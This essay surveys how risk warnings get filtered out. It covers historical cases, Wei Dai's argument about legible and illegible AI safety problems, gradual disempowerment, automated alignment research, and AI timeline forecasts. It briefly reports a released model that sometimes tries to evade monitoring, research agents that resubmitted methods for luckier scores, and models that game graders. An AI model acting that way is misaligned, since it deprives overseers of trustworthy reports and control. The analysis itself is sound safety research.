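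The uncertain cases are also likely to stay uncertain for longer when there is no danger, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. In some cases researchers do eventually reach a verdict, as when Karipidis and colleagues found in a 2024 review for WHO that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

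The definition excludes some errors that matter for other purposes. The false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, and it was a false alarm in the full sense for those who kept their children from getting the vaccine. It doesn't count here because regulators never acted on it, which was a correct rejection.

The sample is also a problem, because most cases came from a handful of critics of regulation who chose examples to make a point. They may have picked controversial cases where the danger was real and overlooked rules that everyone dropped without dispute. The comparison with missed risks is even weaker, because the missed risks come from a separate collection whose editors were looking for them, not from the same list of warnings as the other cases.

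Hansen and Tickner admit that their classifications depend on judgment. For example, they count the flavoring MSG as a real risk, which many food scientists would dispute. They also put nuclear power among the cases where critics took too narrow a view, partly because it is expensive and produces waste. Someone who compared deaths from nuclear power with deaths from coal smoke might classify it very differently.

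### What the cases have in common

The table lists the main cases by what led people to reject or accept the claim. In the last column, "yes" means a preference for simplicity probably contributed to the mistake.

| Case | Main reason for the decision | What settled it | Preference for simplicity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne COVID-19 (rejected) | Uneven burden of proof | Research during the pandemic | Partly |
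| Polar ozone loss (not foreseen) | Cloud reactions missing from models | Measurements in Antarctica | Unclear |
| Castle Bravo's yield (underestimated) | Unknown | The test, but its cause is still unknown | Unknown |
| *Challenger* O-rings (rejected) | Missing numbers | The accident and the full flight record | No |
| Continental drift (rejected) | Weak mechanism, distrust of the method | Magnetism of the seafloor | No |
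| *H. pylori* (doubted) | Conflict with accepted views, low status | Clinical trials | No |
| Handwashing (rejected) | No known agent, seemed too simple | Germ theory | No, the reverse |
| 1970s famines (accepted) | Short, vivid argument | Harvests and death rates | Yes |
| Swine flu (accepted) | Apparent pattern, high stakes | No epidemic | Partly |

These cases offer little evidence that people miss true risks because the risks are complicated. Only airborne COVID-19 partly fits. There is stronger evidence that demanding defensible arguments causes people to miss risks, because experts rejected several true claims that lacked a number, a mechanism or a respected advocate. The clearest failures of simple arguments were false alarms. Because all of these cases are famous, they don't show how often people miss risks or raise false alarms.

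The rejected claims also differ in how hard it would have been to get better evidence. Wegener's critics had to wait for ships to map the seafloor. But NASA and Thiokol could have added the undamaged flights to a chart in one evening, and any hospital in Europe could have tried Semmelweis's chlorine for a month. Before rejecting a warning for lack of evidence, a reviewer should find out how long it would take to get that evidence.

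## Finding the alignment problems that the filter hides

The warnings in most of these historical cases at least reached someone who could reject them. A problem that decision makers can't see doesn't get even that far. Wei Dai thinks that this makes hidden alignment problems especially dangerous, and that solving visible ones can do harm. His argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* has four steps:

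1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment closer.
3. Leaders will probably deploy the system even if it still has problems they can't see.
4. So progress on visible problems leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. He argues that making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He thinks this is usually more useful than working on the solution directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt a fix for a problem it doesn't recognize.

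Dai's post gave no examples of hidden problems, because he expected readers to dismiss any example as unreal. After many requests he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). In it, he worries that AI will give some people enormous power, for instance over future space colonies, which will corrupt them. He also worries that AI systems might manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that AI will make large organizations so easy to coordinate that wealth and power become concentrated in a few of them. It is hard to say what a company would have to show before a release to prove it had solved any of these problems.

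### When solving a problem does harm

A simple model shows what Dai's argument depends on. Suppose an AI system has one visible problem and one hidden one. At the current pace, researchers will solve the visible problem in five years, or in three if more of them work on it. Each year there is a 15 percent chance that someone solves the hidden problem. The table shows the situation when the company releases the system.

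| What researchers do | Leaders wait until they see no unsolved problem | Leaders release after four years regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | Visible problem solved, 44% chance that the hidden one remains | Visible problem remains, 52% chance that the hidden one does too |
| Work harder on the visible problem | Visible problem solved, 61% chance that the hidden one remains | Visible problem solved, 52% chance that the hidden one remains |
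| Make the hidden problem visible | Both solved | First problem remains, 52% chance that the second does too |

If leaders wait, extra work on the visible problem makes it more likely that the system comes out with the hidden one. If they don't wait, the same work removes one danger and adds none. When both problems are equally harmful, the extra work does more harm than good only if the chance that leaders wait is above about 85 percent. When the hidden problem is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 37 percent. (The model ignores any benefits of an earlier release, such as new medical treatments.)

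Making the hidden problem visible also depends on leaders' willingness to wait. If they won't, it helps only by attracting more researchers.

### Whether companies wait

Several commenters under Dai's post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if everyone could see a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

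OpenAI's recent record contains evidence for both sides. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra reached the critical threshold for cyber capability and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. This could be an example of progress on a visible problem clearing the way for a release, as Dai describes. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the company also shipped a model that, by OpenAI's own account, sometimes tries to evade monitoring, which was a visible and unsolved problem. The same article says that OpenAI had paused Astra's training earlier in the year after a safety incident. So visible problems sometimes cause delays, but a company may release a system once a problem looks manageable, even if it hasn't been solved.

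Dai responded to such doubts by suggesting that "legible problems" could be replaced with "problems that are actually likely to hold back deployment". With that change the argument holds, but it covers fewer problems. For example, Dai traced his idea to his unease about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One commenter replied that Carlsmith would work on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because that document was poor. If so, improving the document makes the model better without speeding up its release, and Dai's revised argument gives no reason to avoid this work.

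Research on a visible problem can even delay deployment. If every defense that researchers test against an attack fails, their results give officials a reason for caution. Before avoiding a problem for Dai's reasons, a researcher should therefore ask whether the problem has ever delayed a release, and whether the planned work is more likely to solve it or to show that it is unsolved.

### Legible to whom

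A problem can be legible to one group but not to another. A commenter suggested that people who already worry about AI understand enough to conclude that nobody should be building much more powerful systems yet. The main obstacle, in the commenter's view, is persuading the public and politicians. This would make explaining familiar problems to new audiences more urgent than looking for obscure ones.

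Dai agreed that some people were already doing this, but thought they were doing it badly. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns the public about AI takeover. If MIRI persuades people to hold back AI only because of that risk, and someone then announces a breakthrough in alignment, the public will see no reason to keep waiting, although other serious problems remain. Campaigning on a single simple argument has this drawback even when the argument is sound.

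People also disagree about which problems will become legible on their own. One commenter took a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organization Redwood Research, to mean that Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies can't see yet but will see by the time they deploy very powerful systems. If a problem will become obvious anyway, preparing a solution makes more sense than spending years explaining the problem. That seems right for failures that occur often and do limited damage at first, such as chatbots encouraging users' delusions, but it doesn't work for failures that become obvious only when it is too late to correct them.

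Another commenter listed several causes of illegibility, and they call for different remedies:

- The problem will affect future systems but doesn't affect current ones. A small demonstration in today's systems may help.
- The problem takes a lot of background knowledge to understand. Someone has to explain the missing steps.
- People have a false belief about how existing systems work. An experiment can correct it.
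- The problem is politically or emotionally inconvenient. Clearer explanations may achieve little here, because the audience may already understand it.

### Prerequisites and good reasons for neglect

Dai anticipated one objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. As Dai restates the argument, researchers may need to solve the legible problem of aligning current models to learn how to solve the less legible problem of keeping future models aligned as they become far more capable. Dai questioned how strong this dependency is and asked whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

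Christiano's argument is strongest when someone can name the hidden problem and say what work on visible problems will teach them about it. Without that condition, the argument could justify almost any research on current models. A commenter added that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then run experiments and correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to keep working on a problem after it becomes legible, even though Dai thinks the work may start to do harm at that point.

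A hidden problem may also be unimportant. One commenter suspected that many problems on a list of neglected ones had been neglected "for good reason", and worried that Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six AI models with human papers from 2026, offers some indirect support. When experts reviewed a sample without knowing who had written what, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This suggests most of these ideas were weak rather than overlooked. But the experts belonged to the communities that had passed over the ideas, so they may have had the same blind spots.

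Some problems might also be safe to postpone. The same commenter asked which of Dai's philosophical problems people must solve before building a very capable AI, if they could still correct it afterward. The difficulty is deciding who corrects it. Dai's list includes the worry that human morality often comes from competition for status, with frightening results. If so, an AI that faithfully follows its owners' corrections could still do terrible things.

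### Progress that hides other problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the methods people use on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and RLHF is his main example. He isn't much worried that progress on legible problems will speed up deployment, and he is suspicious of arguments that a good change is bad because of how other people will respond to it.

Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers, and raters notice 80 of them. Training on the raters' scores could remove most of those 80 while teaching the model to make other bad answers look convincing. If raters then notice 10 bad answers and miss 40, the total has fallen from 100 to 50, but the share they miss has risen from 20 to 80 percent.

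There is some evidence of such side effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that reducing one alignment failure can worsen another. Their example is consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details of a question change, but can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show what caused the behavior.

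If Wentworth is right, the harm occurs even if the release date stays the same, and waiting longer won't prevent it, but different training methods might. His claim is easier to test than Dai's, because researchers can train a model against one failure and measure other failures before and after.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Gradual disempowerment, for example, is a problem that some people see clearly and others don't see at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their future even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

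"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by explaining why governments, markets and culture serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting or refusing to buy a product. Another is that these institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and healthy, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that still rely on people will fall behind those that don't. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, who also have less power to make them do so.

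Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct the others can simply move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people stay well off but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

The loss may be hard to notice because people can become richer while it happens. Suppose AI produces 5 percent of a country's output, and AI output grows by 30 percent a year while human output grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, people produce 49 percent more, but their share of total output has fallen from 95 to 13 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

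According to one commenter under Dai's post, Mowshowitz finds the argument obvious, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research seems to think the problem isn't an issue if alignment succeeds. One reason not to worry is that if everyone has an AI system that reliably serves their interests, it will warn them when they are losing influence and help them resist. Those who do worry reply that the overall result could still be bad even if every system served its owner perfectly. For example, an AI adviser that serves a company well might tell it to replace its staff because its competitors are about to replace theirs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people who see the problem can act together, and about who will own the AI systems.

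In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out resistance, conflict and collective action. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote might organize long before they do, and that could stop the process, reverse it or cause a different crisis.

This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they give reasons why resistance might fail. But their conclusion depends on how strong the resistance would be, and neither they nor Jedlička estimate that. Jedlička shows that more futures are possible than the argument describes, but not that the bad one is improbable.

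The argument would probably fail some of the filters companies use. OpenAI's 2025 framework required that a risk be measurable, and no standard test measures how much influence people have lost. But several parts of the argument are testable. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The table extends this approach to the argument's main claims.

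| Claim | Possible test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will replace most human work | Track the share of output that comes from AI | People keep moving into new jobs, and labor's share holds steady |
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work | Compare countries before and after they discovered oil | Rights and public services do as well as in similar countries without oil |
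| Lost influence in one area spreads to others | See whether the companies that automate most gain the most influence over policy | Governments regulate these companies more strictly as they grow |
| People can't reverse the process | Study organizations that take decisions back from AI systems | They do so regularly without losing to competitors |

The oil comparison is the most useful, because the data already exist. Kulveit and colleagues mention "rentier states", which get most of their income from resources such as oil and tend to depend less on their citizens. Norway is a counterexample because it remained a democracy after growing rich from oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so it may show only that strong institutions can survive such a change. Oil-rich countries also still need human police officers, soldiers and officials, so a reassuring result wouldn't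 fully apply to a country that could replace them. The claim that people couldn't reverse the process is the hardest to test, because it could be fully confirmed only when it was too late.

### Giving measurable problems to AI agents

AI agents now do some alignment research, and they are best at problems that already have a test. Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests).

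Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each one proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five tests, the score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

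The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if its improvement on any one test was zero.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods generally worked in longer conversations and on larger models too. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. New agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own starting points.

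As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so the agents' ability to make many attempts is a real advantage.

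People chose the failures and the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can find hidden problems. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. The agents' ideas were also narrow. About 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own improved answers, and 95 percent of those for power-seeking trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Their methods grew more complex over time, but the more complex methods generally did little or no better than simpler ones from the same stage of a run.

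Suppose that, in the earlier model, agents solve the visible problem in one year instead of five but don't help with the hidden one. If leaders wait only for the visible problem to be solved, the chance that the system is released with the hidden problem rises from 44 to 85 percent. If the agents speed up work on both problems equally, the chance stays at 44 percent. Automation therefore strengthens the filter if it speeds up measurable work more than other work, which seems likely at first. But it also makes it more valuable to find a way to measure a hidden problem, because agents can start reducing the problem the same day.

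*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes another way automation could hide problems, even if the agents aren't deceiving anyone. It concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a future model. An agent that learns from human approval will stop making the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones they miss. Agents that share the same training may also repeat one another's errors, which would make 20 studies look like stronger evidence than they are.

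Researchers in many fields correct such mistakes when a later experiment fails. Bowkis and colleagues think this is less reliable in alignment, because the later experiment may be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument is mostly theoretical, and human researchers share some of these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues did find cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, usually by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. But a monitor that looks for cheating may miss an honest mistake.

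### Judging proposals without a score

Where no test exists, someone has to judge which research is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined how well AI models do this for safety research. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

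Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Nearly a quarter of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal or both researchers found it confusing. Others came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or different views of what matters.

To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree on the remaining 92 pairs 77 percent of the time. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark, but it is also an argument filter. A proposal about an obscure problem is likely to drop out if it leaves most researchers unsure. A model with a perfect score would share experts' confident preferences but might still be unable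 to recognize an important problem that the experts overlook.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, matching 60 percent of the preferences. With 92 pairs, that is only just distinguishable from guessing, and if all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do about that well was more than one in three. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability.

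*TASTE*'s comparison of models with people also needs care. In a discussion of the benchmark, one reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before finalizing their answers, while the models had not. One of its creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

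None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41 percent. These scores don't necessarily mean poor judgment, because a model might have consistent preferences that differ from the experts'. The benchmark can't show whose preferences are better, since it measures agreement with the experts and not how the proposed research would turn out.

Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. This bias matters for hidden problems because an AI judge that has it might reject a proposal whose writer argues that the question misses the real danger.

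Other studies also suggest that AI models are better at producing research ideas than at choosing among them. In *rTaste* (2026), agents predicted the results of their own proposed experiments better than a base rate did. But there was no evidence that their top choice was better than the first experiment they had written down. In *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judges proposals by their clarity and polish will therefore tend to overrate those written by AI.

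### Estimating how many problems are still hidden

Some problems stay hidden because nobody has thought of them. Dai's argument is short and easy to follow, and he was surprised that apparently nobody had written it down for decades. Some commenters thought others had already understood it, and one found the core of it in Shlegeris's talk. If even simple arguments can go unnoticed for so long, loosening the filter won't be enough to find these problems, because a looser filter can only let through arguments that someone has made.

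Dai admits to feeling somewhat hopeless about making every problem on his list legible. He suggests instead convincing decision makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so it is risky to decide based only on the visible ones. This is sensible but hard to act on, because it applies to careful and careless developers alike. An official would need at least a rough idea of how many problems remain.

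Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer could estimate the number of safety problems in a system the same way, by asking two teams to list them without talking to each other. Suppose the first team finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which puts the total at around 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

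The estimate will be too low if both teams notice the same easy problems and miss the same others. This is a particular danger with AI reviewers. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with those of human authors, and found that where the models differed from the humans, they sometimes differed in the same way. If two copies of one model each list 20 problems and 18 are on both lists, the estimated number left to find will be close to zero, even if both copies missed most of the problems. The developer would learn more from teams that have little in common, such as engineers and political scientists, or models from different companies working alongside people who distrust them.

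## Scoring simple and complex forecasts of AI progress

People who work with AI companies and people who distrust them usually write for different audiences, and the audience also affects which arguments they make. In August 2025, Buck Shlegeris argued in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that his audience improves his thinking. By "moderates" he mostly means people like himself, who look for safety measures easy enough that a company might adopt them. "Radicals" campaign for burdensome restrictions on AI. Moderates have to persuade company staff, who know enough to notice a bluff and attack the weak step in an argument. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and have to be persuaded to pay attention first. Shlegeris thinks this makes many radicals careless. He conceded that working with companies can make moderates too friendly to them,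 and that having a good audience isn't a strong reason to think their overall strategy is right.

Yudkowsky replied that such circles select for beliefs that sound moderate. He cited Carlsmith's 5 percent risk estimate and a 2020 model that put the arrival of transformative AI around 2050, both from Open Philanthropy reports. He considers both absurd in retrospect and says that people labeled extremists objected at the time. He added that people who love being extreme also go wrong.

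Shlegeris describes a filter that selects arguments for being defensible, while Yudkowsky describes one that selects them by their conclusions. The same audience could apply both by demanding good arguments for every claim and better ones for alarming claims.

One commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely might still work on cheap safeguards because companies will adopt them. Shlegeris was defending a strategy, while Yudkowsky's examples were beliefs. Another commenter objected that physicists have an even better informed audience than moderates do, so the advantage may come from choosing easier questions. Both camps need to know how fast AI will progress, and we can check who was right about that.

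A third commenter, who had found these questions confusing before 2020, argued that calling an old error "blindingly obvious" adds no evidence and that only a prediction made in advance counts. The reply was that some errors are failures of reasoning. If someone finds a counterexample to a published proof, mathematicians can go back and find the step that was wrong all along. This is a fair point, but the critic has to identify the bad step, and people disagree about which step that was in the 2020 model.

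### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built the model to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took this to require roughly a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the model first estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew this figure, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". The unit in the table is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

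| Anchor | What the training computation resembles | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network on tasks lasting up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
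| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the activity of animals' neurons since the first ones evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. (The "horizon" is more exactly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped.)

The other half of the model estimates when that much computation becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that its price would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms, effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of

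2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) ≈ 2.5.

The model gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Which inputs were wrong

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, and no large economy is growing at anything like 20 or 30 percent a year, so nobody can score the median forecast yet. The inputs are easier to check. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander finds that the general approach held up well, because developers have improved AI largely by using more computation. He blames the late date mainly on the assumption that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

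*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that roughly agree with the higher figure. In these estimates, the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't improve directly on a task that no system can do yet. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

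John Crox made a similar correction to a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox raised the growth rate of effective computation from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, based on Epoch AI's measurements. He also assumed that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The model's date for automating the whole economy moved from about 2040 to about 2030. The first change alone would have moved it to late 2034, and the second alone to 2032.

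A simple calculation shows how much each mistake matters. Suppose transformative AI needs 100 million times as much effective computation as developers have now.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2.5 times | 20 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in the image study | 3.2 times | 16 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 5.8 times | 10.5 |
| All inputs grow at the rate Crox used | 12 times | 7.4 |

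So Alexander is right that the input for algorithms explains most of the delay. The table is also relevant to Yudkowsky's charge. If Cotra slowed the rate from the image study, the only recent one, because a later date felt more reasonable, that choice added only about 4 of the 13 extra years.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from August 2022, describes social pressures in both directions. She moved her median to about 2040. Her most important reason was that automating AI research, which is easier than automating all of science, might be enough to transform the world. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly 10 how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She noted that a large change of mind would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to change too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard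 that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends the deeper criticism that multiplying guesses about things nobody understands can't produce a useful number. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this doesn't hold if one input is meaningless. Nematode worms account for over 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the post takes as a sign that the whole process was no longer connected to reality. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

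The input known to have failed was an ordinary, measurable growth rate, not the silly-looking worms. The anchors are still untested, because nobody has found out how much computation transformative AI takes. A commenter under the same post made a better point against long reports by noting that any bureaucracy can produce 169 pages of equations that reach a conclusion it finds comfortable. A report's length is therefore no evidence that its conclusion is right.

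Some people saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the model depended on a few inputs and that Cotra had based one of them on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also criticized the model for using single values where it should have used ranges, which made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

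### How the critics' own forecasts did

In December 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that Cotra's dates were too late, so he gets credit for the direction of the error. But he expected researchers to find a new approach before the current one could succeed. Alexander thinks the current approach simply succeeded sooner. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that letting models reason for longer before they answer was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

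Yudkowsky rarely gives dates, so his forecasts are hard to score. He described his reply to Cotra as mostly "You don't know, I don't know". A commenter under Shlegeris's post took Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks to imply a median of about 2040 for transformative AI, and Cotra's model gave a probability of about 25 percent that it would arrive by then. If it does, the result favors Yudkowsky by only 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favors Cotra by 1.5 to 1. Commenters under Yudkowsky's later post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, mention earlier dates. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, though he has said the bet doesn't necessarily represent a firm view.

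*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents an unflattering record, in which dramatic and confident beliefs about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He once made a short and alarming argument that AI might go from being nearly useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. The argument was wrong on this point, since AI has instead spent several years being useful for more and more kinds of work.

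### What the persuasion tournament found

The best comparison of expert forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions and tried to change one another's minds between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

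| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimated language models in general would miss all of them, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four. AI has also kept improving. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had achieved perfect scores at that year's Olympiad.

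The spending forecasts were even further off. According to a commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion in 2025. Developers passed the superforecasters' 2030 figure before the end of 2024. How moderate a forecast seems therefore depends on the audience. Cotra's report now looks too cautious to people in AI safety, but it was much bolder and much more accurate than the predictions of respected forecasters outside the field.

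The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.32 (superforecasters) or 0.60 (experts) million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01. They were also too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. A general reluctance to predict change can't explain both their underestimates and their overestimates.

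The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

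The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so these results don't yet show whose long-term forecasts of that risk to trust.

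### Extending a line or building a scenario

The best-known simple forecast in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) summarizes METR's finding that the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

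When METR published this in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of just under an hour. Extending the trend line gives three more doublings by December 2026, or about seven hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that forecast was about right or slightly too slow. Other signs also point to acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

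Informed adjustments to the trend line haven't always improved forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier forecast that progress in 2026 would be a little slower than in 2025 to "a decent amount faster".

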